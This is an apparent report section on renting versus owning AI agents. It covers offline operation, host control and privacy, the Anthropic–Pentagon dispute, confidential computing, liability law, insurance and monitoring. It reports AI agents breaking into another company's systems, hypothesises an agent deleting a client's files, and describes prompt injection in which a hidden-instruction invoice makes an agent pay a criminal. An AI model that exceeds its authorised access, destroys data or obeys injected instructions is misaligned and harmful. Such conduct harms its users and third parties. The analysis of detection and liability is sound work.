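Rüb and Gerhards recommend a fallback on the device itself that follows fixed rules, such as stopping a motor when it vibrates too much. They also want simple, non-AI software to check every command from a local or remote model before the machine carries it out, for example by blocking one that would overheat a boiler. Their paper proposes this design but doesn't test how well it works.

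The right fallback depends on the machine. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a car on a motorway has to leave the traffic first, and a walking robot needs power to stay upright. All three need enough computing on board to reach a safe state without help.

Safety features can also depend on the connection. ER 2 can stop a robot when someone comes too close, but Google offers the model through its cloud services, so a robot that relied only on a hosted copy would lose this protection during an outage. Google recommends combining such models with simpler controllers for balance and collision avoidance, and with hardware safety mechanisms.

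### Working without a network

Some agents could wait for a remote model to reply but can't always reach one. An agent that plans repairs on a ship could wait a minute for a reply, but not days for an outage to end. A farm may have patchy mobile coverage, a factory may need to keep working when its internet connection fails, and a secure site may forbid outside connections. Google DeepMind (2025) described its first on-device robot model as useful for tasks that need a quick response and in places with "intermittent or zero connectivity".

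An agent that runs locally still needs suitable hardware. The microcontrollers in sensors and pumps typically have less than 512 kilobytes of memory, far too little for a language model. Rüb and Gerhards suggest using a larger device, such as a Raspberry Pi 5, which has gigabytes of memory and can run a small model. A farm could keep one in a barn and connect its sensors over a local network. The agent could decide by itself when to close a valve and hold harder questions until it could reach a larger model again.

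Battery power is another limit. Pham and colleagues cite tests in which a model with 2 billion weights used about 0.1% of an iPhone 14 Pro's battery for every 100 tokens. At that rate, a 3,000-token step would use 3%. Pham and colleagues also built a small program that stops an agent when it seems likely to fail. It cut the energy wasted on failed tasks by 15 to 20% while stopping fewer than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

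A site without a network could use a closed model installed on site, such as Gemini on Google's own servers, instead of open weights if the model's licence doesn't require regular contact with the developer.

### Running on the machine is not the same as owning it

On-Device 2 can work without contacting Google. But although Google based it on Gemma, whose weights are open, the company supplies it only to selected testers, so people can't get it just by buying a robot with enough computing power.

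The robot may not belong to its user either. Suppose a farmer leases a harvesting robot that runs its model on board and works all day without a signal. The leasing company still owns the robot, and the contract may let the manufacturer install a different model the next time the robot connects. The farmer may have no right to refuse the update, or to keep the robot when the lease ends.

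## What do users gain in privacy and independence by owning an agent?

A provider that rents out agents can read what its customers send, change how their agents behave, raise prices and refuse service. A court or government can order the provider to do any of these things. Users who run their own agents avoid most of these risks, but they have to secure the machine themselves, and the agent still sends data to the websites it uses.

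### What hosts have already done

A model can only work on text it receives in readable form, so an ordinary host can read that text too. With an agent, that text can include emails, documents and notes from the agent's memory. In 2025, an American court made OpenAI keep users' data for longer than the company had promised, because The New York Times was suing it over copyright and wanted evidence from people's chats. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but the court ordered it to keep deleted chats indefinitely, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers who used OpenAI's models.

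OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) reports that chats already saved stayed accessible and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged. In November, OpenAI said it would comply with an order to hand over 20 million conversations while it appealed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) says the sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024, so it included people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

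GPT-4o is the best-known case of a host taking away a model that people wanted to keep. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after protests (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). It retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so that could still have been several hundred thousand people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some of them tried to build their own versions before the deadline. Developers could still rent the original for their own software, so people with split agents could keep it longer than ChatGPT users could.

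Providers can raise prices when they release new models. In November 2024, Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Haiku at four times the price of its predecessor, the small model Claude 3 Haiku, and said the increase reflected the new model's intelligence. Customers could avoid the higher price by staying with the old model, but only as long as Anthropic offered it.

A host's safety rules can also block legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to allow the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order concerns a much larger dispute over what a developer may refuse.

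### The dispute over military uses

The U.S. Defense Department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

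On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. The government designated it a risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

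In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law. Anthropic asked that court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

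Anthropic had less power over the department than hosts usually have over customers. Claude Gov ran on other companies' platforms, and Anthropic could not see how the department used it or technically enforce the two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. But the department still needed Anthropic's agreement, and Hegseth objected to any supplier having "veto power". With open weights, the department would not have needed anyone's agreement, as long as the licence allowed military use.

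The government first justified the designation by suggesting that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude after delivering it. It later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That risk also applies to downloaded models, because their owners can't fully inspect what a model learned in training.

### Whose interests does a shopping agent serve?

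A host may have its own reasons to prefer one purchase over another. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) asks whether systems that know so much about people will work for them. Suppose an agent looks for an internet contract and finds one at $40 a month and an equally good one at $43. The second company pays the host $50 for each new customer. If the agent recommends the $43 contract, the user pays $72 more over two years and would have to repeat the search to find out.

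The host risks losing a customer if the user does find out. A $20 subscription brings in $480 over the same two years. Even if all of that were profit, the commission would be worth taking whenever the chance of losing the customer was below about 10%:

Commission > chance of losing the customer × future profit from the customer

A company that offers an agent for free has no subscription income to lose if the agent favours advertisers. Meta's agent, Muse, is mostly free, and Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Muse's users therefore have more reason than people who pay for an agent to check whether it favours advertisers, though this does not show that it does.

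Negotiation creates another conflict of interest when both sides use the same host. Suppose a buyer's agent has a limit of $900 for a used bicycle, and the seller's agent has a minimum of $700. The host's machines hold both numbers. If the host takes a percentage of each sale, it earns more when the price is closer to $900.

Running the agent at home removes the host's commission, but not any preferences the developer put into the model. A model trained by a company with an online shop could favour that shop. However, everyone who downloads the model gets the same weights, so testers can look for such preferences, and the developer can't later sell an advertiser a new preference in copies that users have already downloaded.

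### Many people's agents under one company's control

A bias too small for one user to notice can have a large effect across all of a host's customers. If Muse's 10 million users each asked for a new internet contract, and Meta steered 2% of them to one internet company, that company would gain 200,000 customers. The same method could change which news people see or which charities they support. A host can make such a change for everyone at once and undo it before anyone investigates.

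Storing many people's data in one place adds to the danger. Apple points out in its introduction to *Private Cloud Compute* that data kept only on users' devices has no central point for an attacker to target. Likewise, a government that wants to watch its citizens could make a few hosts hand over the memories of millions of agents, but it would have to search self-run agents one by one.

Governments can also use hosts to control who gets AI. In July 2026, a month after making Anthropic withdraw two models, the American government was deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to two people cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The White House denied this and said companies made those decisions themselves.

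But centralised control can also restrain a government. Anthropic could refuse to permit mass surveillance because the Defense Department needed its agreement to use Claude. Nobody could do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which any government with enough hardware can download. Hegseth's reply weakens this objection. He said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and one company's refusal achieves little if its competitors agree.

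Spreading agents across many owners makes them harder to monitor or manipulate all at once, but it does much less to limit what a government can do with its own AI. The case against concentration is therefore stronger when it concerns influence over people through their own agents.

### Do competition, contracts and regulation restrain hosts?

One reply is that hosts will lose customers they mistreat. Willison thought the order to keep chats put OpenAI at a serious disadvantage, because paying developers might switch to other providers. Complaints from paying subscribers also brought GPT-4o back in 2025, but they delayed its retirement by only six months. No competitor could offer the same model, because OpenAI kept the weights private. Competition protects customers better when several companies host the same open model.

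Switching providers also takes time. The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that by June 2026, about four months after the break with Anthropic, the Defense Department had completed roughly two-thirds of its move to other suppliers. A household has far fewer systems to change, but it may have trouble transferring its agent's memory.

Contracts protected some of OpenAI's customers from the order to keep chats. The order did not apply to its Enterprise and Edu plans, or to developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the replies. People with ordinary accounts had no such protection. Providers also generally promise not to train on business customers' data, while users of consumer plans have to opt out, according to TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide from a German government-funded project.

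It is also hard to check whether a host follows its contract. Apple notes that outsiders usually can't verify a host's promise not to record data, and that an update could start recording it by accident.

Regulation had mixed results. OpenAI complied with the order while it was in force, though it said the demand did not meet its own privacy standards. When the order ended, OpenAI no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The dispute over Claude is another warning, because the California court blocked one designation while the case continued, but the court in Washington declined to suspend a similar one, as MeriTalk also reports. Their final rulings came six to seven months after the government acted.

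These restraints work best for large customers and on prices. They protect individuals less and can't stop a host from obeying a valid court order. Moving to a different arrangement can protect users more, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Can an outside host read the data? | Can the price rise? | Who can change or withdraw the model? | Who can refuse a use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | Yes, usually including the memory | Yes | Provider | Provider |
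| Split agent | Yes, whatever the software sends | Yes | Host or developer | Host or developer |
| Open model from a hosting company | Yes, whatever the software sends | Yes, but other hosts compete | Host, though the customer can use the same weights elsewhere | Host; the licence may also forbid some uses |
| On-site closed model | No | When the contract allows | Customer or developer, depending on the contract | Developer, through the contract |
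| Self-run agent | No | Only for electricity and new hardware | User | Nobody directly; the licence may forbid some uses |

### What a self-run agent still gives away

An agent that runs entirely at home can sort files on a disk without revealing anything, but it has to share information with other companies when it works online. To book a flight, it must give the airline the passenger's name. Its searches go to a search engine, and if it uses a Gmail account, Google holds the messages whichever model reads them. A self-run agent that spends all day on the web may therefore reveal almost as much as a hosted one, though to many companies instead of one.

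An owned agent's data is also only as safe as the machine it runs on. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) studied the programs that people use to run models at home and found that keeping a prompt on the device does not by itself keep it confidential. The connection that other programs use to reach the model could expose the prompt, the text could remain in the computer's memory, or an application could save a copy. A household that leaves its agent open to the internet may be worse off than one that rents from a company with a security team.

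A court can still order an owner to hand over the agent's files. But the owner would normally know about the order and could challenge it, while most of the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep had no part in the case.

### Data rules and electric utilities

Some organisations choose where to run an agent mainly because of rules about their data. TRAIBER.NRW recommends local models for patient records and confidential designs, partly because European companies may be unsure whether a foreign provider could access data in its cloud. It says a data centre in the company's own country is a suitable alternative. An organisation can therefore rent an agent and still comply with a rule about where data must stay, as long as the host is where the rule requires.

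Electric utilities face stricter limits. Their planning files would help an attacker because they show which lines and power stations the grid depends on. American rules restrict who may see detailed engineering information about critical infrastructure, and reliability standards require utilities to control access to information about the computers that run the grid. The rules don't ban cloud services, but a utility has to know who can reach its data, which is difficult when a cloud provider's engineers can reach it too.

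Etingov and Biswas could use rented models for their simulations because they used public datasets. A local model would protect confidential data, keep working without a connection, and stay the same from one study to the next, which makes results easier to compare. Etingov and Biswas suggest placing small agents near the instruments that measure the grid, so that only a summary has to reach the engineers.

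For this work, a utility can't choose a model on price and capability alone. It may have to use a weaker open model or pay to run a closed one on its own site. It could also rent from a host that can't read the data, if its regulator accepts the technology.

### How a host can run a model without reading the data

That technology is confidential computing, which decrypts the text only inside a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave. Ordinary end-to-end encryption, which messaging apps use, doesn't work here because the model needs the text in readable form. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared confidential computing with other methods, including calculation on data that stays encrypted throughout, and concluded that it was the only practical one.

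Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too difficult for the model on an iPhone. It works in five steps:

1. Apple photographs the parts of each server in high resolution, seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. A security component in the server holds a private key that nobody can copy.
2. The server calculates a fingerprint of its software, which would change if anyone altered the code. It then signs the fingerprint. This signed proof is called an attestation.
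3. The user's phone compares the fingerprint with a public log of approved software. Apple can add to the log, but it can't remove an entry without others being able to tell.
4. If the fingerprint matches, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers with approved software can open it. The other machines in the data centre pass it on without being able to read it.
5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, sends back the answer and deletes the data.

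Apple also left out the remote-access tools that engineers normally use to repair servers, because they could expose users' data. Each request to Apple's servers passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address. This makes it harder for an attacker to direct one person's requests to a compromised server.

In 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding work, including agents that use tools. Google runs the machines, but iPhones will send data only to software that Apple has approved, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview that summer.

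### What confidential computing can't guarantee

The attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, forged attestations for Intel's protected environments using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, as Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A dishonest host has both, unlike a stranger on the internet. Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks, so customers still have to trust whoever runs the data centre. For the most sensitive components in Google's data centres, Apple requires proofs from two independent manufacturers, which should make forgery harder.

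An attestation also proves only which software is running, not that it is safe. Apple publishes the finished programs for researchers to inspect, though this may take up to 90 days, and it publishes only part of the source code. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) adds that the promise to keep no data can hold only if Apple doesn't use the system for training.

Agents need a lasting memory, but Private Cloud Compute deletes everything after each request. The memory therefore has to stay on the user's device or in storage that only the user can unlock, as Meta has announced for Muse. Confidential computing protects only privacy, and the host can still retire the model, raise the price or close the account.

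A host that can't read its customers' data also can't look through it for misuse in the usual way. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Meta's Incognito Chat, which uses similar technology to keep conversations private even from Meta. Hosts could instead run automatic checks inside the protected hardware. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues that privacy technology can support strong safeguards of this kind. But if a check misses a new form of misuse, the host's staff can't go back through old conversations to find it.

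## Who pays when an agent causes harm, and does that favour renting or owning?

Using an agent also exposes other people to its mistakes. Suppose a bookkeeper shares an online folder with a client who is a self-employed plumber. The bookkeeper asks an agent to tidy the folder, and the agent deletes everything in it. The plumber pays a specialist €3,000 to recover three years of invoices and €1,000 to recover family photographs. The plumber didn't choose the agent and has no contract with the company behind it. Where the agent ran affects whom the plumber can claim from, and European law treats the photographs differently from the invoices.

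### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, meaning they pay for the damage a defective product causes even if they were careful. Under the new rules, software counts as a product, which lawyers used to disagree about. This includes AI systems and applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud.

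A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. An agent that empties a folder when asked to tidy it may well fail that test, but one that was clearly told to delete the files probably would not. A manufacturer can't escape liability just by warning that agents make mistakes. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

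The plumber has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, such as the agent's logs, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the plumber only has to show that a defect was likely, and the manufacturer can try to rebut this.

These rules could cover the photographs but not the invoices, because they exclude data used for work, even if it is also used privately. If the client were a company, it could not claim at all, because only individuals can. The rules also exclude purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes.

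The directive protects physical property better. If a robot damaged a van that the plumber used for both work and family trips, the plumber could claim for the damage.

### How many countries are ready?

Each EU country must write the directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany then published its law on 27 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. At least four of the 27 countries had therefore finished just before the deadline.

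If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't use the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the government for the delay.

The old rules also still cover products that were already on sale. If a company launched a hosted agent in Europe in September 2026, the new rules would apply only after an update changed it substantially, because the directive would then treat it as a new product. A model downloaded in November may never come under the new rules unless someone modifies it.

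### If the agent was hosted

With a hosted agent, the plumber can clearly claim for the photographs from the company that supplies the agent as a cloud service, because that company counts as the agent's manufacturer. If the company is outside the EU, the plumber can also claim from the agent's importer or the company's authorised representative in the EU. The company's contract with the bookkeeper can't limit what it owes the plumber.

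A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This is much harder for a host, because a product stays under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. The host is liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe, although the directive doesn't require anyone to issue updates. If a hacker exploits a defect, the host still owes the victim full compensation.

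Keeping control of a model also weakens another of the host's defences. In most countries, a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. A developer's control over downloadable weights may end on the day of release, but a host's control continues, so the host would struggle to use this defence if the harm came from a type of attack that researchers had described a year after launch. Liability normally ends after ten years, but every substantial modification restarts that period.

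### If the agent was split

Now suppose the bookkeeper ran OpenClaw on an office computer and rented the model. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Publishing code for anyone to use isn't commercial in itself, but charging for it is, and so is collecting users' personal data for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility. If OpenClaw's developers qualify for the exemption, the plumber can't claim from them under the directive.

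The company that supplies the model could still be liable, but the plumber would have to show that the model was defective. The company might answer that the model only proposed deleting the files, and that OpenClaw should have asked the bookkeeper before deleting them. The fault could also lie in OpenClaw's settings or in a misleading note in the agent's memory.

The plumber would have a simpler claim if a company had built OpenClaw into a product and sold it to the bookkeeper. That company would be liable for the whole product, including the free software inside it.

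### If the bookkeeper ran modified open weights

In the third version, the bookkeeper downloads a Qwen model, fine-tunes it on old letters and trains it to delete files without asking. The plumber could try to claim from Alibaba, which developed Qwen. Alibaba might rely on the open-source exemption, but giving a product away can still be a commercial activity, and Alibaba earns money by running Qwen on its cloud service. A university that published a model for research would have a stronger case for the exemption.

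Courts will also have to decide whether weights count as software. The directive excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", and doesn't mention weights. A developer could argue that it only published a file of numbers. The plumber could reply that the file produces nearly all of the agent's behaviour and that the directive explicitly covers AI systems.

Even if the directive applied to Alibaba, the company could say that the bookkeeper created the defect by removing the safeguard. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it to others or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

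- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

Training the model to write friendlier letters would probably not meet the second condition. Removing the confirmation step probably would, although Alibaba may have foreseen such changes when it published the weights. A person who modifies a product can also avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part they didn't change. This is hard to prove with a neural network, because fine-tuning can affect behaviour the user didn't mean to change.

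The bookkeeper could be strictly liable for harm caused by using a substantially modified agent on clients' files, even without selling it to anyone. Januschewsky thinks that businesses using AI only internally don't become manufacturers, and gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. But the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and putting a product into service can mean using it for the first time in a business. A person who ran the same agent only for private purposes would not be strictly liable.

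| Arrangement | Who might pay for the photographs | Who might pay for the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | The provider, even if it was careful | The bookkeeper, or the provider if it was careless |
| Split agent | The company that supplies the model, if the model was defective | The bookkeeper, or a careless supplier |
| Self-run, unmodified weights | The developer, if the directive applies and the weights were defective; otherwise the bookkeeper, if careless | The bookkeeper |
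| Self-run, substantially modified weights | Possibly the bookkeeper, as manufacturer | The bookkeeper |

### The invoices and the law that Europe dropped

For the invoices, the plumber has to rely on each country's ordinary contract and negligence law. The bookkeeper is the easiest person to claim from, because they have a contract with the plumber under every arrangement. To claim against a developer, the plumber would normally have to prove that the developer was careless, which outsiders can rarely do.

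The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. Both businesses and individuals could have used it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

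OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and Sam Altman later suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a law that also covers testing. The product liability rules would probably not cover an accident like the Hugging Face break-in during testing, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor put into service.

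### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act sets duties in advance and fines companies that break them, but it doesn't compensate victims. Its strictest rules for AI systems cover "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. The provider, which the Act defines as the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. The deployer, the organisation that uses it, must follow the instructions, assign someone competent to oversee it and keep its logs. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have these deployer duties.

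The bookkeeper's agent is probably not high-risk. But a bank that rents a finished agent for assessing loans is normally only a deployer; if it builds one from downloaded weights, it is also the provider and has both sets of duties, which gives it a reason to rent. Fine-tuning a model doesn't usually bring the separate duties of a model developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, those apply only if the modification took more than about a third of the computation used to train the original.

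Breaking a safety rule in the Act can also help a victim's case, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. However, Stanciuc notes that amendments have delayed a core part of the Act. The rules for developers of general-purpose models are further along. In Jahangir's (2026) interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains that the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from these developers and fine them since 2 August 2026.

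### American law

In the United States, the plumber would rely mostly on state law. The simplest claim would be that the bookkeeper was negligent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand described carelessness as skipping a precaution that costs less than the harm it should prevent:

Cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

If copying the folder first takes the bookkeeper five minutes, worth about $3, and the agent has a one in 500 chance of causing a $4,000 loss, the copy prevents $8 of expected harm, so by this test the bookkeeper was careless not to make it. But many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

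The plumber could also argue that the agent was a defective product. American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts haven't settled how far it applies to software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead if they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a ruling from an appeals court.

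The law of principal and agent seems to fit AI agents mainly because both use the word "agent". Under that law, an employer pays for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer was careful. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, says that a computer program can't be an agent in this sense, only a tool of the person using it. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* that courts can still borrow from this area of law by holding the people and companies behind AI to an objective standard of care.

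However, a software company can itself be a legal agent of its customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening software. A host whose software makes decisions for its customers may therefore face claims directly.

The suits against OpenAI could settle some of these questions. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The company, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has strong protections for young users. These cases mainly concern what a chatbot told people, but rulings on defective design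 or inadequate warnings could also apply to agents.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't specify how to divide the cost between them. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for defects. A deployer that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it could be liable as a developer. As in Europe, a user who modified open weights would take on more of the risk.

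### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost, since that person then has a reason to avoid it. Suppose a host has 100,000 users, and each user's agent has a one in 200 chance per year of deleting data worth $4,000 to someone else, for an expected harm of $20 per user per year. For $2 per user per year, the host can keep a copy of every deleted file for 30 days and prevent 90% of that harm. Someone who runs their own agent might need two hours a year to arrange the same protection. At $40 an hour, that costs $80 to prevent $18 of harm.

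In this example, the safeguard gets built if the host is liable but not if individual owners are. The developers of free agent software could also build it once for everyone, but they have no legal reason to because of the open-source exemption. They may do it anyway because users want it.

Some precautions are easier for the user to take than for the host. The bookkeeper knew that the folder held someone else's only copies and could have kept the agent out of it, but the host couldn't have known. If the host always paid, users would have less reason to be careful. Under the European directive, the host may have to pay the plumber in full for the photographs even if the bookkeeper was also careless, but it can try to recover part of the money from the bookkeeper under national law.

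### When the person responsible can't pay

Liability also works badly when the responsible person can't afford to pay for the damage. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $500,000 of damage, and a $1,000 precaution would remove the risk. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. But an owner with only $50,000 can lose at most that much, so their expected loss is $500, which is less than the precaution costs. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that people in this position take too little care and engage in risky activities too often.

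Victims therefore have a reason to prefer hosted agents, because a large host can usually pay. A small host may not be able to, since one fault can affect many customers. If a bad update led 1% of 10 million users' agents to cause $4,000 of damage each, the bill would be $400 million. Meta could pay that, but most start-ups could not. The European directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for cases where nobody can pay, but doesn't require them to.

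### Indemnities mostly cover copyright

A host's money helps its customers less than it helps other victims. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise to cover certain legal claims against many of their business customers. These promises mainly concern copyright and other intellectual property, so they wouldn't help a bookkeeper whose agent deleted a client's files.

Standard terms can even leave the customer worse off. Outside Europe, OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users capped its liability at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever was greater, which is at most $240 on a $20 monthly plan. The same terms required businesses to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims arising from their use of the service, so if the plumber sued OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the bookkeeper to cover the cost. Large customers can negotiate better terms, which gives them a reason to rent that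 small businesses don't have.

Someone who downloads open weights usually gets even less. The Apache 2.0 licence supplies the model "as is" and excludes the developer's liability as far as the law allows. The European directive overrides such terms for people injured by a defective product, but not for a business that loses money or work data.

### What insurers cover

In the United States, the standard general liability policy covers damage to tangible property and defines electronic data as not tangible, so it may not pay for an accident like the plumber's, though many businesses assume it would. Home insurance usually has a similar restriction. Cyber insurance covers hacking and other security failures, but an agent that uses a valid password to delete files may not count as a security failure. The bookkeeper is most likely to be covered by professional liability insurance, which pays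 for mistakes in work for clients.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some of these policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several types of policy, including professional liability, that applies to almost any use of AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. Insurers can pay for one large accident, but they worry that a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once.

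Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system causes a loss by performing worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and regular audits. This approach suits hosted agents, because an insurer can assess one agent and cover many of its users. A bookkeeper's modified Qwen model would need its own assessment, which could easily cost more than the insurance. Self-run agents do have one advantage for insurers, because their owners don't all install the same faulty update on the same day.

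### How liability changes the choice

For everyday tasks, liability probably adds little to the price of renting. In the example above, the host would spend $2 per user on the safeguard and pay out another $2 for the remaining harm, a total of $4 a year, compared with $240 for a $20 monthly subscription. A business that handles other people's property may pay this willingly to have a well-funded company share the liability, particularly if its insurer or clients insist on it.

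The cost could be much higher for agents that control machinery or give medical advice, because they can injure people. A host can respond by adding safeguards, charging more or refusing those tasks. If it refuses, some customers will give up and others will run open models themselves. The riskiest work could then move to people who have less money to pay for harm and more trouble getting insurance.

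## Who can see what an agent is doing?

Someone has to notice what an agent did before anyone can stop it or claim compensation. A provider can watch a hosted agent from the inside, but only the owner can watch a self-run agent that way. Everyone else must judge an agent by the requests it sends them. Even those with inside access may not be paying attention. In 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own models had broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic took about three months to discover a similar case.

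### Five places to watch from

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent opens an emailed invoice that contains hidden instructions, follows them, and pays €900 to a criminal. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It works because a model receives its user's instructions and the text it is reading in the same stream of tokens.

The model's host has a good chance of noticing when hidden instructions in an invoice lead an agent to request a payment. The agent software sends the record of the task with every call to the model, so the host receives the invoice, the instructions and the payment request. But the host sees only what passes through the model. If the model writes a script that makes 200 payments, the host sees the script but may never learn whether the payments went through.

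The agent software carries out the payment, so whoever runs it can record the amount, the recipient and the bank's reply.

The bookkeeper's internet provider learns much less. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, so the internet provider can see only the servers' addresses, the times and the amount of data. A connection to the bank looks the same whether or not the payment is legitimate. An employer that monitors its office network usually sees the same information. If the agent is hosted, the employer can't see the connection to the bank, because it starts in the agent provider's data centre.

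The bank sees the payment and knows whether the bookkeeper has paid this account before. It can block a suspicious payment without knowing that an AI agent made it. But the bank sees only its own part of the task, as does every shop or website the agent visits.

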